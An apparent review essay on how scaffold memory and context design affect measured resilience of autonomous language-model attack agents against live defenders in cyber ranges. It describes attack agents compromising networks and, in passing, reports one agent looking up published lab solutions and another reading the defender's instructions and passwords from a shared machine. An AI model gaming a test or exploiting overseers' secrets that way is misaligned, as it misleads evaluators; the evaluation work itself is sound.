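# How memory and context design change the measured resilience of AI attack agents

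## Attack agents, scaffolds and what resilience means

An attack agent is a language model that uses software to act on a computer network and tries to compromise it without human guidance. Governments, AI developers and security firms build these agents to find out what an attacker could do with a model. They usually run them in a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. They give the agent a goal, such as reaching a certain database or gaining control of a group of machines.

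A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is the software that manages its prompts, memory, tools and action loop. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment and structures the model's reasoning and planning. A test of an attack agent therefore always measures the model and scaffold together, which matters most when someone is defending the network. If a defender changes something during the attack and the agent then fails, the model may have been unable to work out what had happened, or the scaffold may never have given it the evidence. An assessor who blames the model for a fault in the scaffold will underrate the risk, because an attacker can switch to a better scaffold without waiting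 for a new model.

### One turn of the loop

Attack agents work in a cycle. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into observe, plan and act, and most other designs differ only in detail.

A turn begins when the scaffold assembles the context, the text that the model will read at this step. The context typically holds the goal, a description of the available tools, the recent history of actions and results, and whatever the scaffold has stored from earlier. It must all fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one step. The model then writes a reply that names an action, such as trying to log in to a particular machine. The scaffold extracts the action from the reply, runs the matching tool and collects the output, which it may shorten before passing on. Before the next turn starts, the scaffold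 updates the memory by adding the action and the result to the history. In some designs it also copies important findings into a state record, a structured store of hosts, credentials, findings and attempts that sits outside the history.

The model retains nothing between turns, so it has only the information about the attack that the scaffold supplies again each turn. Over a long attack, this becomes a severe constraint. The Last Ones, an earlier range from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has an attack chain of 32 steps, each of which can take many turns. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI used a standard agent there that alternated reasoning with tool use, on a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). No defender responded. To keep such long runs going, the scaffold used compaction,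 which replaced older history with a shorter summary.

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source attack frameworks and two simpler baselines on the same set of challenges, mainly using DeepSeek v3.2, and found that memory management was a key factor in performance. They argue that success in long attacks depends on whether the scaffold records critical facts correctly, keeps them, and uses them in later decisions. However, their targets were fixed and no defender responded, so a fact about the network that the agent recorded correctly would mostly stay correct. When a defender does respond, the agent must also discard facts that are no longer true.

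### The replaced password

We use one example throughout. Early in an attack, an agent finds a server's administrator password. The password works, the scaffold stores it, and the agent plans the rest of its route through that server. Hours later, a defender spots an unusual login and changes the password. The agent is not told, and its next login fails. To recover, it has to recognise that the password no longer works, discard the stored password so that it does not resurface twenty steps later, and find another route to the goal.

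This is a defender response, a change the defender makes during the attack. Hardening, by contrast, closes weaknesses before the attacker reaches them. If the defender had replaced the password before the agent found it, the agent would hold no false information, and we could learn little about its memory from its failure.

Recovery can fail at four places in the scaffold, which are easiest to see by following the failed login through the loop.

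A failure first reaches the model as tool feedback, which is what the scaffold shows it of the results of its actions. A login can fail because of a mistyped name, a connection fault, a disabled account or a new password, and the message may not show which. The scaffold can obscure the cause further. If it trims long outputs, it may remove the relevant line, and if it stops a slow tool after a fixed time, the model may see only that the action did not finish. When the feedback doesn't show the cause, the model may reasonably try again.

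Suppose the message is clear and the model concludes that someone has changed the password. That conclusion stays in the message history until the history outgrows the context window and the scaffold summarises it. If the summary keeps "obtained the administrator password for the server" but drops the later refusal, it correctly records an important event but wrongly implies that the password still works. The summary could also keep the refusal but omit a second account the agent had found, which was its best chance of recovery.

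The state record can also contain stale entries. The entry for the old password was true when the scaffold made it, but became false when the defender changed the password. If the scaffold only adds entries, or doesn't record when a credential last worked, it will keep inserting the old password into each new context as though it were valid. The model then reads a history in which the login failed alongside a record that lists the password as valid. Deleting every credential after one failure would create a different problem, because a brief network fault would then make the agent lose a working password.

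An agent may keep following its old plan even when the model has accurate information in its context. Replanning means revising the next steps after new evidence or a failure. Some scaffolds prompt the model to replan, and others leave it to the model to decide. An agent that doesn't replan may try small variations of the same login until its budget runs out, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to detect it. An agent can also overreact by abandoning everything it has learned and surveying the network from the beginning.

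These faults look much alike from the outside. If a log shows many attempts with a password that no longer works, the cause could be any of the four, or the model could have had all the evidence in its context and misread it. Only the misreading is a limit of the model, and a final score of "failed" does not distinguish it from the other causes.

### Resilience and how to express it

Resilience is the degree to which an attack agent still reaches its goal when a defender responds. It is a property of the model, scaffold, network and defender together, so a description of a model as resilient is incomplete without the other three. In the earlier example of the replaced password, an agent with mediocre memory may recover by luck if the network has a second way in, but even the best possible agent fails if that server was the only way through. The agent also faces a different problem when the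 defender replaces one password and overlooks a second than when the defender isolates the server.

The simplest way to put a number on resilience is retention, the success rate with a responding defender divided by the success rate without one, on the same network:

R = D / U

Here D is the defended success rate and U the undefended one. The ratio is meaningful only if the model, scaffold, budget, starting position and definition of success are the same in both conditions. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 undefended runs and 4 of 20 defended ones, retention is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. An agent that loses this much is brittle, meaning its success rate falls sharply once a defender responds. Brittleness has no agreed threshold and, like resilience, describes the tested combination.

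When an agent never succeeds without a defender, U is zero and retention is undefined. Reporting retention as 0% would be a mistake, because a test gives no information about resilience if the agent cannot compromise even the passive network. Small values of U are nearly as bad, because a single run can change retention greatly. An agent with one success in 20 runs in each condition has a retention of 100%, but one more undefended success would have made it 50%, and one fewer would have made it undefined. For the agent with 16 undefended successes, one more lowers retention only from 25% to 23.5%. The relative standard error of U over n runs is about √((1 − U) / (nU)). With 20 runs, that is roughly 11% when the true rate is 0.8 and 97% when it is 0.05, before any error in D.

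Retention also does not show how often an agent succeeds. An agent that wins 2 of 20 runs in both conditions has full retention, yet it beats the defender half as often as the brittle agent above, which wins 4. Assessors therefore need to publish D and U alongside the ratio.

They also have to specify what counted as success. In a single-run comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that closely matches the running example, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network while a defender agent replaced its passwords. The attacker still gained control of the domain, the network's central system of accounts, so it lost nothing on that measure. But it compromised 6 hosts instead of 11, which would be 55% retention, and took about three times as long.

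### Elicitation

Any measured success rate also reflects how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools, scaffold and compute to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what a capable, motivated user could get from the same model. Nobody can directly observe what such a user could get, so any figure for the gap is an estimate.

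A scaffold's effect on an agent's performance can be very large. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a corporate network with no supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for the leader, Claude Mythos. Once Booz Allen gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, it rivalled Mythos. The article calls the network defended, and the network had intrusion-detection sensors, but the article describes no team changing it during the attacks. Booz Allen also sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so it has an interest in concluding that cheap software can make a mediocre model dangerous. Outside security, though, *ClawsBench* (2026) shows a jump of similar size. On office tasks in simulated workspaces, added instructions and skills raised success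 rates from 0–8% to 39–63%, depending on the model, while the best five models differed by only 10 points.

Both comparisons are between a useful scaffold and almost none. *ClawsBench* calls its low baseline an information floor, because the bare agents lacked basic knowledge of their environment and many runs ended within three steps. The difference between two working scaffolds may be much smaller, and more engineering does not always help. In tests by Peng and colleagues, two general-purpose coding agents with minimal prompts scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the frameworks designed for attack.

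Resilience is also hard to measure because better elicitation can raise or lower retention. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of undefended runs and 10% of defended ones, a retention of 25%. A new scaffold that doubled undefended success without improving recovery would leave defended success at 10% and lower retention to 12.5%. If the scaffold also handled stale entries well and raised defended success to 60%, retention would rise to 75%. Developers who tune a scaffold only on passive networks have little reason to improve how it handles stale entries, since keeping an old password does almost no harm where passwords never change. An agent can therefore be well elicited for the undefended test but not for the defended one.

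### Why the question matters now

Until recently the question was mostly theoretical, because agents struggled even on passive networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route in. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

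GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Runs of that length would give a defender many hours to make the agent's stored facts false.

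AISI's hardened cyber range ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security operations centre and no incident response by people or by AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. A misconfiguration gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports AISI's view that they in effect began with a foothold already inside. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside separately.

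In the terms used above, Zero Energy gives U but not D. The observed U for GPT-6.2 Astra is 100%, so if AISI repeated the test from the same starting position with a responding defender, the observed retention would equal the defended success rate. Retention for GPT-5.6 Sol is undefined on this range because its observed U is zero. That zero is provisional, since AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz lists better scaffolding among the changes AISI thinks could improve them.

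Guessing D from the undefended scores would be unsafe. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security company Irregular found a sharp rise in overall cyber capability but almost no change in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. These figures don't measure resilience, because evading detection is a different skill from recovering after a defender has acted. They do show that a model can get much better at attacking while barely improving at one of the skills it needs against a live defender.

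That summer, the research organisation RAND had already argued for a change in testing. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, a set of hacking challenges with no active defender. People assisted by 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones. The agent solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers concluded that passive targets were close to losing their value as a measure, and that relevant assessments will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that tests of offence alone also leave out any help AI gives defenders. They acknowledge that exercises with live defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that results will depend on the defenders' skill.

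## What tests against responding defenders have found

Few researchers have run the kind of test that RAND called for. *ZERO-APT* (2026), which sets one language-model agent to attack and another to defend, notes that existing attack agents face static targets that neither detect nor respond. Its defender has three strength levels, set by how much ordinary activity the logs contain and whether the defender receives intelligence about the attacker. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) reports that a coordinated group of agents beat a single agent on security puzzles, but it included no live defenders and makes no claim about robustness against a defence that adapts.

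The most direct evidence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacker on the same networks with and without a defender. The attacker captured nothing against the strongest defences, but the reasons varied by case, and few had much to do with how well the agent recovered.

### The same attacker with and without a defender

The attacker in these comparisons was Claude Opus 4.6, which is much less capable than the models that solved Zero Energy. It ran in CAI, Alias Robotics' open-source scaffold for security agents. It began on one machine with standard security tools and no map of the network. The researchers started each session with a single message and gave no tactical help, although they sometimes typed "continue" when the agent stopped to wait for instructions.

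The defender was also a language-model agent. It ran either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller security model meant for an organisation's own machines. It had administrator access to the hosts it protected and could block connections, stop programs, replace passwords, isolate hosts or set up decoys.

The main comparison used two networks from MHBench, an open-source range platform, one with 6 hosts and the other with 30. Each host held a flag, a hidden token that proves the attacker took control of that host. Sessions lasted an hour. The researchers tried three defender placements: one defender on a single important host, a separate defender on every host, and one central defender with control of the whole network. On the larger network, they tried the single-host defender in three positions.

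The table gives the results with Opus 4.6 as the defender, with retention calculated from the flag counts.

| Network | Defended hosts | Flags captured | Reported defender success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | None | 6 | – | – |
| 6 hosts | One web server | 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 6 hosts | All, by either method | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 hosts | None | 20 | – | – |
| 30 hosts | One web server | 18 | 40% | 90% |
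| 30 hosts | One database server | 20 | 33% | 100% |
| 30 hosts | One employee machine | 21 | 30% | 105% |
| 30 hosts | All, by either method | 0 | 100% | 0% |

With alias2-mini as the defender, the counts were the same except on the employee machine, where the attacker took 20 flags. The researchers give one result for each condition, so a difference of a flag or two could be due to chance.

Two of the paper's claims overstate these results. The introduction describes a fall from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the attacker took at most two-thirds of the larger one. The abstract puts attacker success against defenders at 0–55%, but the results include 18 of 30 flags (60%) and 4 of 6 (67%).

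### When 33% means no effect

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues score a defender by the share of all flags that the attacker failed to capture. This credits the defender with flags the attacker would have missed anyway. On the 30-host network, the attacker facing no defender never found the way into the part that held the ten databases, so it missed 10 of the 30 flags. A defender that did nothing would therefore have scored 33%.

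The defender on the database server scored exactly that. It secured a machine in a part of the network that the attacker never reached, and the attacker took the same 20 flags as before. On the employee machine, the reported score of 30% means the attacker did slightly better than it had with no defender.

The same 33% on the 6-host network reflects a real loss, because the attacker took all six flags when there was no defender. The defender secured the main web server within minutes, but the attacker turned to a second web server that had the same weakness and no defender, and from there it reached all four databases. It took its first flag after 53 minutes, or 38 minutes when alias2-mini was defending, compared with 29 minutes with no defender. It finished with four flags against each defender, so the one-hour limit probably isn't why it missed the other two.

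The attacker recovered largely because an equivalent server was still open. The 30-host network had ten such web servers. When a defender made one of them unreachable, the attacker lost that server and the one employee machine behind it, which accounts for the two missing flags. In both cases, the defender closed the server before the attacker had taken it, so the attacker had little outdated information to discard.

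### Prevention counted as defence

The zeros are even weaker evidence about recovery, because the defenders had usually closed the network before the attacker had gained anything it could lose. Defenders finished their initial hardening in 3 to 15 minutes. Without a defender, the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag on the small network and 22 minutes on the large one.

This is hardening, even though it took place while the attacker was active. A robust agent would also have 0% retention on a closed network, so this result doesn't show that the agent was fragile.

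On the 30-host network, the defenders blocked so much incoming traffic that every server became unreachable, which few organisations could tolerate for long. The researchers had told them to keep services running, but the flag score did not measure whether they did. Disconnecting every machine would also have scored 100%.

An earlier contest shows how much defenders' measured success depends on whether they must keep services running. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. Each team protected a vulnerable machine while attacking the other team's identical copy, and a match lasted 15 minutes. Defenders fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of the 46 cases (two per match). The rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers also required all services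 to stay running, and to 15.2% when they further required that nobody break in. Attackers gained access in 28.3% of cases. Defence was significantly more successful than attack only under the loosest definition, which required just one fixed weakness.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested hardening alone, with a similar requirement. Agents running GPT-5.4 mini proposed changes to an emulated company network. A scripted attack then ran on the changed network, and the system compared its progress with a run on the original. The system rejected any change that cut off legitimate access to the local network or the internet. Of the changes it generated, 46.7% both disrupted the attack and preserved that access, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. When accepted changes were combined, the first four cut the number of steps the attack completed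 by 52%, and later ones added little. This reduction was far smaller than the complete shutdown on MHBench.

Frydman and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers that replan. Because the attack stays fixed, any difference between the two runs comes from the change to the network. This design works well for testing hardening, but it cannot measure resilience because the scripted attack cannot recover. A resilience test must instead keep the defender's behaviour as constant as possible while the attacker adapts.

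### Two longer exercises

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested their attacker on two professional exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies training networks to governments and armed forces. In the main defended runs, each side used a team of agents running Opus 4.6, and the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. The researchers call this head start a common convention, but it gives the defender time to harden the network, so the results reflect prevention as well as response. An attack succeeded if the attacker gained full control of a host.

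The 55% retention figure given earlier comes from an exercise on a company network of about 20 hosts. The attacker discovered 13 of them, and the researchers report their results out of 13. The 55% compares 6 hosts in the defended session with 11 in the better of two undefended sessions. The other undefended session also ended with 6, after several workstations crashed. Retention would be 100% measured against that session and 71% against the average of the two undefended sessions. The crashes are a good reason to prefer the higher baseline, but the defended figure also comes from a single session, and bad luck could have affected that result too.

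In this exercise, the defender replaced all the domain's passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. That system's logs had recorded the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker found a new administrator password in the logs and used it to take control of the domain.

This only partly resembles the replaced password example, because the researchers call the defender's replacement of the passwords proactive and do not describe the attacker losing a password it had already been using. The attacker may therefore have had no stale entry to discard. The reported tripling of the time taken also needs care, because it compares the lengths of whole sessions, 4 hours 11 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The researchers date the theft of the domain's password data to about four and a half hours into the defended session.

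When alias2-mini defended the same network, it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. But alias2-mini then replaced no passwords and eventually locked itself out. The attacker took 11 hosts in 4 hours 45 minutes, almost the same result as with no defender. With the same attacker, scaffold, network and undefended baseline session, retention was therefore 55% against Opus 4.6 and 100% against alias2-mini.

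The other exercise linked two organisations with about 15 hosts in total. Without a defender, the attacker eventually took over 16 hosts, including machines outside the original network plan. It took over none when there was a defender, regardless of which model was defending.

The gap between 16 hosts and zero is misleading because the attacker had far more time in the undefended condition. It took about 48 hours over several sessions to reach 16 hosts, whereas the defended runs lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. The attacker had reached 3 hosts after 4 hours 10 minutes in one undefended session, and 8 after 11 hours 24 minutes in another. Those are better baselines for runs of this length, and they suggest that the defender may have prevented the loss of a handful of hosts rather than 16.

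The two defended runs also reached zero in different ways. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours failing to get around the block. But it held no hosts inside the network and had only one machine to attack from, so it had little means of recovering.

The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attack. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, already in place, kept the attacker out. Because this nearly undefended run also ended at zero, the network itself or chance may explain part of the zero against Opus 4.6.

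The attacker scanned and guessed passwords so noisily, despite instructions to be stealthy, that the researchers think their tests probably overestimate how well a defender can detect an attack. During development, it also got around the defender in a way no real attacker could, by reading the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, from a machine the two agents shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. A tester who missed such a leak would have wrongly concluded that the attacker was good at recovering from the defender's actions.

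### Losing access and getting it back

An attacker can show recovery only if it first has something that the defence takes away. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It tested six combinations of model and scaffold on real web applications and on eight company-like networks with 156 internal hosts. Some networks had antivirus software, decoy systems or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious behaviour, such as repeated failed logins.

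In some runs, antivirus software deleted a file that an agent was using to keep its access to a host, and the agent altered the file and quickly got back in. Regaining access after a defence has removed it is closer to resilience than most of the results from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. But the agents also kept setting off honeypots, which are decoy systems that alert a defender, and left warnings in the logs, giving a human team plenty of chances to find them.

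Liu and colleagues do not report results for the same network with and without its defences, so nobody can calculate retention from their figures. Comparing defended networks with undefended ones would not solve this, because the networks differ widely in difficulty. The deleted files show that agents can recover, but not how often.

The benchmark also gave agents one of three levels of hints at the start. The lowest included only the addresses of the entry points, the middle added a map of the network, and the highest added known weaknesses and other specific clues. Each attempt on a network had a limit of 500 steps and two hours. The table shows the average share of tasks solved over three attempts.

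| Model | Scaffold | Entry points only | With network map | With map and known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

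The map alone made little difference to most systems, and several did slightly worse with it. Information about specific weaknesses helped all six. On the web applications, the main obstacle was finding where to attack. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of those tasks with no hints, 32.1% when it was given the vulnerable pages, and only 33.0% when it was also given the type of weakness.

Hints would complicate a measurement of resilience. They raise the undefended success rate, which makes retention easier to estimate, but they also give the agent other weaknesses to try when the defender closes one. An agent with hints could therefore have higher retention than the same agent without them, even if its memory and replanning were no better.

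Results also varied a great deal between repeated runs. Without hints, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 31.7% of the network tasks per attempt, but it solved 43.9% of them at least once in three attempts. Because of this variation, the single runs in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* can support only rough conclusions. The figures for Opus 4.7 also exclude 12 attempts that ended because the model refused to continue. Excluding them makes sense when measuring capability, but a test of how often the public model completes an attack would have to include them.

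### Missing and moving baselines

Every attacker in the 2025 contest faced a defending agent, so the 28.3% access rate is a defended success rate, and there is no undefended rate to divide it by. Comparing attacks on teams that fixed a weakness with attacks on teams that did not cannot fill this gap, because attackers gained access more often when the opposing team fixed something (8 of 25 cases, or 32%) than when it fixed nothing (5 of 21 cases, or 24%).

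Fixing weaknesses probably didn't help the attackers. Obvious weaknesses were probably easier for both sides to find, and an attacker could get in before the defender made its fix. Only runs on the same machine with no defender could separate these effects. In a few of the failures, Balassone and colleagues couldn't tell whether the attacker had missed the weakness, attacked it incorrectly, been stopped by the defender or done nothing. People also had to step in when agents struggled with one of their tools, so the contest did not measure purely autonomous attacks.

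Even a test with a proper baseline can be unreliable if the defence changes between runs. Prinos and Brush (2026) found this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, when they ran 20 tests over nine days on a network of eight hosts. The defence was Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product that detects attacks on computers and can respond automatically. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated security tester from their own company, Horizon3.ai. They distinguish NodeZero from attackers based on language models, so their results are more relevant to the defence than to attack agents.

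The researchers ran two baseline tests two days apart, on the same network with the same settings. The product's automatic response system blocked 111 actions in one and 991 in the other. It also began to use kinds of block that had not appeared earlier.

Part of the problem was that alerts from earlier attacks built up until the product treated the hosts as high-risk. In early trials it then disabled accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacker's actions so quickly that several tests in a row produced almost no results. The researchers started clearing this history between runs, and the next two baselines had only 2 and 71 blocks. Some drift remained that they could not control.

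This could easily bias a comparison of scaffolds. Suppose an assessor tests one scaffold on Monday and another on Wednesday. If the product has become stricter in between, the second scaffold will look less resilient even if it is just as good. Clearing the product's history, alternating the order of the scaffolds and repeating the undefended baseline would reduce the risk. Without those steps, a record of unchanged settings is not enough to show that the defence behaved the same way in both tests.

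Prinos and Brush mainly studied defence agents, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Cisco security model and chose some of the product's settings. The settings the agents chose accounted for only 51 of the 4,758 blocks recorded after the baseline tests, and the product's automatic system made the rest. The true share may be higher, because the product logs repeated blocks under these settings only once an hour for each process.

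In the later tests, the automatic system disabled essentially only the account NodeZero had used to enter the network and left alone the other accounts NodeZero used. An attacker's apparent resilience to this product could therefore depend on how many accounts it had collected before the product acted.

### Scaffolds compared without a defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared three scaffolds, but on an undefended target: Dante, a commercial training lab with 15 machines and 27 flags. Sessions were limited to about eight hours, and all three scaffolds used CAI and the same tools. In the single-agent scaffold, one agent did all the work. In the multi-agent scaffold, a main agent started others that worked in parallel with separate contexts. The team scaffold also let those agents communicate through a shared channel.

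With Opus 4.6, the single agent captured 14 flags and the multi-agent team appeared to capture 19. When the researchers examined the team's run, they found that an agent had looked up published solutions to the lab. They could verify only 14 of the team's flags as legitimate, and they invalidated the run. Counting all 19 would have made the team look 36% better than the single agent.

The choice of model mattered more in this test. The older Opus 4.5 captured 8 flags as a single agent and 6 as a multi-agent team, while alias2-mini captured 1 as a team. The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers report only the best result for each combination. The 8 flags came from the best of ten runs, and eight of those runs lost their connection or broke down early.

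The three arrangements tied on Dante, but they could still differ in resilience. If a defender replaces a password, agents with separate contexts may each have to discover the change. In a team, one agent could tell the others after a single failed login, or it could keep passing them the old password.

The researchers did not test these possibilities. They chose the team arrangement for both professional exercises because they judged that it had done better in those exercises' undefended sessions, and they never ran a single-agent scaffold against the same defender. They compared several scaffolds without a defender but tested only one of them against a defender.

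*AGENTCYBERRANGE* has a related gap because each of its six systems paired one model with one scaffold, so GPT-5.5's lead could be partly due to its scaffold, Codex. Three of the models ran in Claude Code, and their scores without hints ranged only from 11.4% to 15.0%, but no model ran in two scaffolds. Liu and colleagues also tried PentestGPT-V2, a system designed for security testing, on some cases that all six had failed. It failed too, largely because it didn't search for passwords and internal information that would have made the next step possible. The specialised scaffold didn't overcome the obstacles in these cases, but it may have an advantage in easier ones, which they didn't test.

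These studies can't show whether a scaffold changes resilience, because none of them ran at least two scaffolds with the same model, each with and without the same defender.

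## Message history, context limits and summaries

The evidence on how scaffolds handle history comes from tests without a responding defender, mostly of agents that write software or do office work. These tests show what each method loses, and those losses could matter more once a defender acts. In the running example, the agent finds the administrator password at turn 20 and a second account at turn 45. The defender later changes the password, and the agent's login first fails at turn 300.

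### Four ways to handle a growing history

The simplest scaffold keeps every message and sends the whole history to the model at each turn. This loses nothing, but the cost grows quickly. If each turn adds k tokens, the model reads nk tokens at turn n, and over the whole run it reads

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1) / 2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes the full history every turn, it processes about 5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the length of an attack roughly quadruples the total. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) note in *The Complexity Trap* that some providers charge as little as a tenth of the usual price for text the model has recently processed. That lowers the bill, but a long enough history will still exceed the context window.

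The full history contains everything the model needs to recover: the password worked at turn 20 and failed at turn 300, and a second account exists. The model may still overlook these facts because, according to earlier research cited by Lindenbauer and colleagues, models make poor use of information buried in a long context.

A scaffold can instead keep only a sliding window of recent messages. This needs no extra calls to the model, but it loses early discoveries, however important they are. Peng and colleagues found that CHYing, an attack framework that cut its history to the last ten messages, often repeated things it had already tried. In the running example, such a window would lose the second account long before turn 300. It would also lose the record of the failed login soon after the attempt. If the agent then came across the file with the old password, it would treat the password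 as new and try it again.

Some scaffolds also shorten individual outputs. AutoPentest, another attack framework that Peng and colleagues describe, keeps only the first and last 3,000 characters of any command output longer than 30,000. If the second account appeared in the middle of a long listing, it would never reach the model.

The third method hides old tool output but keeps the model's reasoning and actions. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested it in SWE-agent, a software-fixing scaffold, by replacing output older than ten turns with a short placeholder. This saves a lot of space because tool output made up about 84% of the text in an average SWE-agent turn. The history still grows, but more slowly.

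A hidden result then survives only if the model wrote it down. Once both outputs are hidden, the history still contains two logins with the same password, but not the fact that the first succeeded and the second failed. If the model wrote "the password no longer works" after the failure, that conclusion stays in the history, but if it moved on to another command without comment, the evidence is gone. The second account is also lost unless the model mentioned it at the time.

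The last method is compaction, which most popular agents now use, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Some agents combine methods. For example, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, removes old tool output separately and writes a summary if the conversation still grows too long. A summary can keep a fact from turn 20 for the whole attack, but it requires an extra call to the model, which has to predict which details will matter later.

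A summary can mislead the model by leaving out a refused login or by mentioning it without saying when it happened. Without the time, the model may conclude that the refusal was an early mistake and that a successful login followed. If the summary omits the cause, the model has no basis for choosing between trying again, which makes sense after a network fault, and giving up on the password, which makes sense after a defender has changed it.

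The timing of a summary also matters. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes summaries that compress the newest context as heavily as the rest, so the agent has to use time and tokens rediscovering what it had just learned. If the scaffold wrote such a summary at turn 305, the agent could lose the record of the failed login almost immediately. Many scaffolds reduce this risk by leaving the last few turns intact.

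### What the methods cost in practice

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) compared several methods on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. GPT-5.6 Luna powered the agent and wrote the summaries. Each figure is an average over three runs of 168 tasks.

| Method | Success, all tasks | Success, hard tasks | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.1% | 69.8% | 12.1 |
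| Oldest messages dropped | 53.2% | 18.5% | 30.0 |
| Summary | 76.8% | 57.1% | 18.6 |

On easy tasks, all three methods scored between 95% and 98%. They differed more on hard tasks, where the agent needed to remember more from earlier steps. With this model and benchmark, the agent used 16% more tokens with summaries than with the full history because it took so many extra steps. Summaries did save tokens in the other three combinations of model and benchmark, and in one of them the agent did slightly better with summaries than with the full history (84.2% against 82.1%).

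These tasks were short. With the full history, the longest input averaged about 12,500 tokens, and the researchers set small context limits to force compaction. Keeping the full history is therefore a fair baseline for what an agent could do if it forgot nothing, but it is not practical for an attack that uses tens of millions of tokens.

Lindenbauer and colleagues got a more favourable result for shortening history. They tested five set-ups, all using 2025 models, on 500 real software problems. Hiding old output cut the cost by more than half in four of the five. In four set-ups, neither hiding output nor summarising it changed the success rate by more than about three percentage points. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, solved 40.4% of the problems with its full history, 36.4% with old output hidden and 31.4% with summaries.

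Summaries also lengthened some runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries, compared with 44 when old output was hidden. The researchers suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. An attack agent could likewise keep trying a route that a defender has closed, though persistence would help it if another route were still open.

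The best setting also depends on the scaffold. When the same team used the ten-turn window in another scaffold, OpenHands, performance fell sharply and recovered only when they widened the window to 58 turns. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in its history, which fill up a small window, while SWE-agent removes some of them. An assessor who copies a memory setting from one scaffold to another could therefore weaken an agent without noticing.

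### What summaries add

A summary can also introduce claims that were never in the history. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. The model that writes the summary therefore adds plans to the record, and the agent that reads it later cannot easily tell them from the facts.

In one task, a user asked the agent to copy yesterday's habit log but noted that they had not meditated today. The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". Min and Chen used language models, working from a written protocol, to trace 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Nothing the agent had observed supported 22 of those entries, and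 three contradicted its observations.

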